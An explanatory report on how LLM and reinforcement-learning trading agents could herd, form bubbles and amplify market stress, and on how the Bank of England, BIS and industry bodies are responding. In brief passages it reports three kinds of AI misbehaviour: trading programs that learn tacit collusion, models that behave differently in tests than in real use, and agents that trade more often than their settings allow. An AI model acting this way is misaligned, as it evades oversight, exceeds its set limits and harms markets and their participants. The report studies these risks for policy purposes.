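The asset pays a dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5%, which makes the asset worth 60. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If all six forecast 200, the price is about 193, so a shared forecast nearly brings about the price it predicts. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Groups of people had produced bubbles in five of six earlier runs of the same experiment.

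When all six agents ran on the same model, the results depended heavily on the model. Of the 15 models, four formed bubbles in every run and one did so in 40% of runs. Three kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

The researchers then put six different models in one market. Only two of the six had formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, but about half of the 50 mixed-model runs produced one, so using several models didn't reliably stabilize the market. Some bubbles appeared in the second half of a run, after 25 fairly calm periods.

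The models also behaved differently depending on which other models were in the market. Among copies of itself, Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60. Alongside five agents running Qwen3-14B, a model that forms bubbles, it soon began to predict what the others would forecast and followed the trend. A firm that tested Gemini only with copies of itself would have missed this behaviour. In the market with the Qwen agents, Gemini earned 535.5 points a period and made the price swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini, tested in its place, earned 320.1 and made them smaller.

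These agents forecasted prices but never chose a position size. A fund's limits could keep an extreme forecast from producing a huge holding. But a fund that uses the Kelly rule, where a higher expected return means a larger bet, would turn much of the agents' optimism into larger positions.

### Agents that don't imitate can still trade alike

Some experiments have found that LLMs follow the crowd less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave LLMs a test that other researchers had run on 32 finance professionals in London. In the test, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time and sees what earlier traders did. In the basic version, the price already reflects those earlier trades, so a trader does best by following the hint.

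Depending on the version of the test, four language models followed their hints 61% to 97% of the time, while the professionals did so 46% to 51% of the time. The models ignored their hints and traded on other people's actions in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. In those decisions, the models mostly traded against the crowd.

This doesn't conflict with the findings of Ross and colleagues, because the two experiments measure different things. In Hansen and Lee's test, each trader receives a separate hint, so agents that trust their own hints will often disagree. In the simulation with hostile commentary, every agent has the same information, so those that trust it make the same trade without copying each other. If fifty funds' agents ignore each other but read the same news, a low tendency to imitate gives little protection against them all making the same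 trade.

Hansen and Lee also found an error the models shared. They gave very few rational answers when a red hint meant good news and a green one bad news, the reverse of the usual convention. The models had presumably all learned the convention from human-written text, and if every agent misreads its hint in the same way, having fifty independent hints does not help.

Trading programs can also learn to limit competition without any agreement. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises simulations by Dou and colleagues, in which reinforcement-learning traders earned more than they should have under competition by reacting too weakly to their information. Sometimes each program held back because trading more aggressively would trigger retaliation from the others. In other cases, the programs had all learned the same mistake, which happened even in efficient markets.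 Prices became less informative in both cases. Review thresholds flag trades that are too large, so a firm would have trouble using them to catch programs that trade too little.

### How far the results apply to real markets

Ross and colleagues' simulation probably exaggerates the damage from a false story in one respect. Its only other traders act at random, so nobody else can recognise a bargain. In a real market, some investors would check a company's accounts and buy while the misled agents sold.

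The agents are also more alike than real funds would be, because they have the same commentary and start with the same portfolio. According to Ross and colleagues, agents on different models act alike in their market mainly because the matching portfolios make them run out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real funds start from different positions, use their own data and write their own prompts. This difference is smaller when a trade is crowded, because the funds then hold similar positions.

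Other simplifications make the simulated market safer than a real one. Its agents have limits on cash and holdings, but no lender can force them to sell after a loss, so the loop of losses and forced sales seen in August 2007 can't start. The market maker never withdraws, whereas real ones did that month. The price rule also divides net orders by the number of traders, so if every agent sells ten shares, the price falls as far in a market of 100 agents as in a market of ten. In a real market, selling 1,000 shares would usually push the price down further than selling 100. The simulation can therefore show what happens when LLMs make up a larger share of traders, but not what happens when the total money they control grows.

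The simulated agents trade without a risk department. A fund could have a hard limit on each position, a volatility formula outside the model and a person who can stop trading. These controls would all reduce the harm from one misled agent, but they would help less against fifty misled agents with moderate positions.

The models in these experiments are quickly becoming outdated. Lopez-Lira used GPT-4o, and Hansen and Lee's newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while DXRG was already testing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the link between ability and agreement holds, newer models may be more alike than those in the study, but a trend among seven older models isn't enough to establish that. Frequent updates could make funds less alike for a while if they update on different dates, but a provider that changes a widely used model could also alter many funds' positions on the same day.

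Ren and colleagues describe TwinMarket, a simulation of up to 1,000 LLM investors that reproduced the frequent extreme price moves and alternating calm and volatile periods of real markets. A simulation can match those patterns even if its agents agree far more or far less often than real funds' systems would, so researchers would need to measure agreement in live trading. Standard measures of herding exist, but Ren and colleagues found no study that applied them to live LLM agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

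### Project Logos

Central banks are building a simulation that could fill some of these gaps. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, launched Project Logos on 4 June 2026 with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank of England. The Bank of England was already using simulations to study AI risks, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

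Under the plan in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), LLM agents will act as portfolio managers and decide how to divide money among assets. The project will therefore test position sizing, unlike the forecasting experiments. The central banks will also compare the agents with managers that follow fixed rules, which Ross and colleagues' market did not include. If both groups sell together after a shock, the language models may not be the cause, and a regulator would do better to examine the constraints that all the managers share.

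The partners want to learn what makes the agents' decisions correlated. A BIS project poster also lists examining whether agents amplify shocks under stress and testing ways to change their behaviour. The project could, for example, give every manager the same loss limit, then stagger the limits to see whether fewer managers sell on the same day. BIS has not said whether it will test human approval of large trades. It plans to produce a working prototype and a report. In late August 2026 it still listed the project as ongoing and had posted no results.

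## The Bank of England and the combined effect of many firms' agents

Bank of England officials were worried about trading agents well before Project Logos began. Their description of the danger changed little between 2024 and late 2026, but they came to expect it sooner and to doubt that controls inside each firm would be enough.

### From a distant risk to a regular warning

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, gave an early version of the warning at the University of Exeter in May 2024. He described "deep trading agents", partly autonomous AI systems that human traders may not fully understand. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he thought these agents might make markets more volatile or collude in ways that are hard to detect, and he warned that heads of trading would be held responsible.

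In April 2025, the Bank of England published the committee's first full report on the subject, *Financial Stability in Focus Artificial intelligence in the financial system*. The report covered four sources of risk: trading, banks' and insurers' own use of AI, firms' dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. That October, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall named herding as something that could go wrong, and said that if the Bank spotted a problem, it would tend to talk to the firms first and then to regulators.

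Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed in a letter published in April 2026 and said it was already running simulations focused on herding, according to Reuters. The same month, the Financial Policy Committee published its request for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. It still saw little advanced AI in core trading, so the request was about what firms might do next.

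Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further at a European Central Bank forum in June. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she agreed that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but thought this could change quickly. She argued that regulators should ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what models do, as well as whether each firm uses its models competently.

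Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech listed on the Bank of England's *Speeches* page as "Principals and Agents". He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. He had already given the first two warnings in his 2024 speech. The third matters because sellers need buyers, and market makers partly withdrew in August 2007.

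Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions. The committee applied this lesson mainly to cyber and operational risk. On markets, it thought agents reacting to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended.

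The committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, and called for safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give their agents. This principle is sensible for one firm, but an agent's authority is a poor measure of how much it adds to the combined effect of many firms' agents. An agent that can change a position by at most $4 million has little authority, but it could be one of fifty that all sell on the same afternoon.

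### Why a sensible threshold can be too loose

The Bank of England set out the economic argument behind these warnings in the record of the committee's March 2026 meeting. It wrote that firms' private incentives to use agents might not reflect "negative externalities", which are costs that fall on people other than the decision-maker. The committee's examples were more payments fraud and markets more prone to sharp movements. The committee did not discuss review thresholds, but the argument applies directly to them.

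In the earlier example of fifty funds that hold the same stock, one fund sells $2.3 million after a price fall and pushes the price down another 0.05%. The fund still holds $16.7 million of the stock, so the extra fall costs it about $8,000. The other 49 funds hold $19 million each and lose about $466,000 between them. A fund that sets its threshold by its own possible losses counts only the $8,000.

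To see the effect on the threshold, suppose that a review costs the fund $500 in staff time and delay, and that the losses it prevents are proportional to the size of the change. A review is then worthwhile for any change larger than

threshold = cost of a review / losses prevented per $1 million of change

If reviews save the fund an average of $100 per $1 million, its best threshold is $5 million. If they also save other firms $150 per $1 million, the best threshold for the market as a whole is 500 / 250 = $2 million. Changes between $2 million and $5 million therefore go unreviewed even when each firm sets the threshold that is best for itself. A fund that lowered its threshold alone would pay for extra reviews that mostly benefited its competitors.

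The $466,000 isn't a net loss to society, because the lower price that hurts the funds holding the stock benefits whoever buys it next. The wider harm comes when losses force other funds to sell, or when a disorderly market makes it more expensive for companies and governments to borrow. That harm may be close to zero on a calm day but can be large when many funds are near their limits, so no fixed threshold is right for both situations.

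A review helps other firms only if the reviewer stops trades that would hurt them, but the reviewer works for the fund making the trades. In August 2007, cutting positions was prudent for each fund that did it, so a conscientious reviewer would probably have approved the cuts. The externality argument is therefore a stronger case for rules that change what every firm does before a shock than for lower review thresholds.

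Regulators apply such rules to one group of investors, liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which help pension schemes match their assets to their future payments, often with borrowed money. In autumn 2022, falling gilt prices forced these funds to sell, which pushed prices down further. Regulators then required them to hold enough cash and other liquid assets to survive a severe fall. In the committee's view, these buffers helped the LDI sector stay resilient when gilts fell again in early 2026.

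The second shock was an easier test. Ten-year gilt yields rose by 0.74 percentage points between the start of the war and the committee's meeting in late March, whereas yields on the longest gilts rose by more than a point within days in 2022. But buffers are useful in a market with AI because a regulator can require them without understanding how a fund's software chooses its positions.

### What to do about trades that nobody approves

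Regulators wrote the existing rules without autonomous agents in mind, and Breeden called it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do. She was talking about shopping and payments as well as trading, and gave no figures. At the hypothetical fund, checking all 2,000 changes a day would take more than forty reviewers, which suggests that she is right about trading.

Her claim is compatible with having a person approve the largest changes. But even if a person approved every change, combined selling would still be a problem, because fifty reviewers at fifty firms would each see one ordinary sale. Breeden raised three other possibilities, all as questions for research rather than proposals.

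The first approach is simulation. The Bank has already run multi-round stress exercises in which firms report how they would respond to a shock, learn what the others did, and respond again. It is now experimenting with simulated agents through Project Logos. A more direct test would be to run firms' actual sizing software through the same kind of exercise. After each round, the organisers would estimate how far the firms' combined sales lower the price, and give every firm the new price for the next round. This would show how strongly sales and falling prices reinforce each other.

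This works well for a formula, which always gives the same output for the same inputs. It is less reliable for an LLM agent. Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. A firm may also have changed its model or prompt by the time a real shock arrives.

The second possibility is to build public-policy goals into the agents' own objectives. For a program trained by reinforcement learning, one could change the score it tries to maximise:

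score = fund's profit − λ × losses caused to others

With λ at zero, the program's objective includes only its own fund's results. With a larger λ, it would sell less or more slowly after a price fall. This addresses the externality at its source, but it is hard to see who would adopt it. The program can't calculate the second term without data on other funds' holdings. A fund that adopted it alone would also keep more of a falling stock than its rivals did, using the money of clients who did not hire it to stabilise the market.

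Enforcement would be difficult too. An LLM agent's objective is largely text in a prompt, and some of DXRG's agents traded far more often than their frequency setting called for. Agents with the same public goal might also act more alike. If every agent learned to wait during a sell-off, they could all reach their loss limits at the same time.

Breeden's third possibility is a market-wide guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

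### How market-wide halts work

US stock exchanges already have circuit breakers, which depend on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | All US stock trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | The same again |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

These halts apply to everyone, whatever caused the fall. Trading can also pause in a single stock. If a large US company's share price moves about 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes and stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. European exchanges mostly rely on single-stock pauses.

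A trading halt gives people time to find out what is happening and gives buyers time to arrive. Even a very short halt can help. On 6 May 2010, during the sudden fall known as the flash crash, a Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds. Prices stabilised and soon began to recover. This is encouraging for a market of AI agents, since a brief pause can interrupt a feedback loop that runs faster than anyone can react. However, the pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling, with a few trading for a penny.

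The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. An industry working group later concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, and the exchanges that run the halts took part in the review.

The main objection is that a halt traps people who need to sell. The fund whose leverage rose to 4.75 after a loss must sell $60 million of stock to return to 4. If the market closes first, the fund still has too much leverage and its lender may still demand cash. It can sell something else, such as government bonds, but that spreads the fall to a market that was calm. A halt can also cause selling before it begins. With the index down 6%, a fund that expects trading to stop at 7% has a reason to sell at once, and those sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

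China's circuit breaker of January 2016 is a well-known warning. It stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in a share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The index reached both limits on the first day. Three days later the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system after four trading days. Share prices were already under pressure, so the circuit breaker did not cause the whole fall. But the limits were very close together, and after each first halt traders had good reason to sell quickly before the second.

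AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect. The limits are public, so an agent can calculate how close the market is to one and sell within seconds. A regulator could keep the limits secret, but then honest investors would not know when they might lose the ability to trade.

A halt triggered by a fall in an index would also not have taken effect in August 2007, because the S&P 500 never fell by as much as 3% on the quantitative funds' worst days. No exchange can halt all gilt trading at once, because dealers trade most gilts directly with clients and with one another.

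A narrower kill switch could stop only AI systems, but an authority would have to know which orders came from them. European firms must be able to trace each order to an algorithm, but that doesn't show whether an LLM agent, a trained program or a 20-year-old formula chose the quantity. Business Quarter raises a similar problem with consumers' agents, since a bank will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

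Even with perfect labels, the switch could do harm. It would stop the agents that were buying along with those that were selling. If AI systems had become important market makers, it would also remove much of the market's liquidity when it was most needed. And it would leave every firm with whatever positions it held when trading stopped.

Breeden's use of the word "faulty" raises another difficulty, because if fifty sound models each make a reasonable sale, an authority that looks for a fault before acting will not find one. A market-wide guardrail would need to respond to prices or the combined volume of sales, whether or not any model is faulty.

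In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), written for a Federal Reserve conference at Jackson Hole, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier argues that agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to predict the agents. As a different kind of protection, he proposes dividing markets into segments to preserve a human fallback. If one segment stopped, people could presumably still trade in another. But each segment would have fewer buyers and sellers than a single market, so a large sale would move its price further.

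His argument also bears on circuit breakers. If agents can anticipate officials better than officials can anticipate agents, it is risky to rely on someone to choose the right moment to stop the market. Brunnermeier favours simpler, more robust rules for central banks, with less deliberate ambiguity. A fixed limit is simple, but agents can sell ahead of it more easily than any other kind.

### The industry's reply

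FMSB gives good reasons to think that existing controls address much of the risk. Caps outside the AI limit a model's exposure, even if nobody understands the model. They also limit the firms' combined exposure. If fifty firms each cap a position at $20 million, together they can't hold more than $1 billion, however similar their models are.

FMSB adds that risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task rather than the AI technique itself. This is an argument against rules aimed only at AI. The crowding of August 2007 and the hedge funds' sales of gilts in early 2026 did not depend on AI. A limit on borrowing could have reduced both, whereas special rules for LLM agents would not have applied to either. As models become harder to interpret, FMSB would put more effort into monitoring what they do and less into explaining why.

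FMSB objects that much of the concern assumes full autonomy. It describes systemic risk from highly autonomous AI, and AI systems interacting without people, as "not yet a reality in financial markets".

FMSB's illustrative case of two corporate bond dealers is a good test of the argument about caps. Suppose each dealer's reinforcement-learning agent treats the other's purchases as demand, so both keep buying and raising their prices without any news about the bond's issuer.

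If each dealer has a position limit of $20 million, the loop ends when both reach it. A 5% fall in the bond would then cost each dealer $1 million, which a large dealer can easily afford. Ordinary limits contain the problem in this case, as FMSB says, but they may not if the bond is thinly traded. Suppose that only $4 million of it trades on a normal day. The dealers' combined $40 million is then ten days of trading, and neither knows about the other's position. When the price turns and both agents sell, the position limits have no effect, because they don't restrict how fast a firm sells. A limit on losses could make matters worse by forcing both dealers to sell on the same day.

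Caps therefore control the growth of a crowded position much better than the exit from it. The total they allow is also arbitrary for the market as a whole, because each firm sets its own cap without knowing how many others have done the same.

The Bank and the industry disagree less than this exchange might suggest. Both consider the danger limited today, and Breeden cites FMSB's own review as evidence that firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks. FMSB accepts that the scale or novelty of an AI system could outpace particular guardrails, and it leaves policymakers to anticipate future risks. The two differ mainly on whether each firm's own controls will still be adequate once agents are common. On that point, past cases in which firms sold at the same time without AI support the Bank.

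### International rules still focus on the single firm

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from major economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI on 10 June 2026. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England contributed to the 12 practices, which cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. A firm could do well in all four of these areas and still sell at the same moment as everyone else. The practices would make faulty models rarer, but they would do less to prevent sound models from making the same trades at once.

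The EU has a similar emphasis. ESMA's 2026 guidance covers in detail how a firm should cap its own orders and manage changes to its own algorithms. In the US, Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, argued in 2023 that AI could encourage herding if many firms relied on the same underlying model or data source. He also thought that guidance on how each firm manages its models would not be enough, even if it were updated. US bank regulators replaced their model guidance in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI.

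### What supervisors can see

To act on joint selling before it happens, a supervisor would need to know what firms hold together, how their software would respond to a shock, and what the firms' systems have in common. The Bank has parts of this:

| What a supervisor would need | What the Bank of England has |
|---|---|
| Firms' combined positions in the same asset | Detailed figures on hedge funds' borrowing against gilts, and some on their borrowing elsewhere |
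| How much firms would sell after a given price fall | Firms' answers in occasional stress exercises |
| Which models and suppliers firms rely on | Surveys, and conversations with firms |
| How much each agent can do without approval | Broad categories of autonomy in the 2026 survey |

The borrowing figures are the most useful. The committee used them to report on the hedge funds' deleveraging within weeks, and to show that the funds with the highest leverage in gilts also had large positions in US and European government bonds. The same record describes work to find gaps in the Bank's data. There is less evidence outside the UK bond market. In the November report, the Bank of England attributed part of a rise in French government bond yields to hedge funds cutting their positions, citing "market intelligence", which usually means talking to people in the market.

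None of these figures shows who or what chose the size of a position. The AI survey is also too infrequent to track model changes, which a fund can make overnight.

A register of the models behind firms' sizing systems would be a modest improvement. It would show how many funds could change their behaviour on the day one supplier updates its model. But it could miss similar behaviour among funds with different suppliers, since Ross and colleagues found no clear sign that models from different companies agreed less than models from the same one. It would also omit each fund's formula for converting forecasts into positions, which can matter as much as the forecasts.

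A supervisor would learn more by asking each large fund how much of its main holdings its systems would sell after a fall of, say, 5% or 10%, and adding up the answers. The funds would not have to reveal their models, but the supervisor would have to keep the totals confidential, because anyone who knew them could sell first. The funds would need to recalculate their answers whenever they changed a model, a risk budget or a leverage limit. Because the same few funds borrow heavily in several countries' bond markets, the Bank of England would need help from authorities abroad to get a full total.
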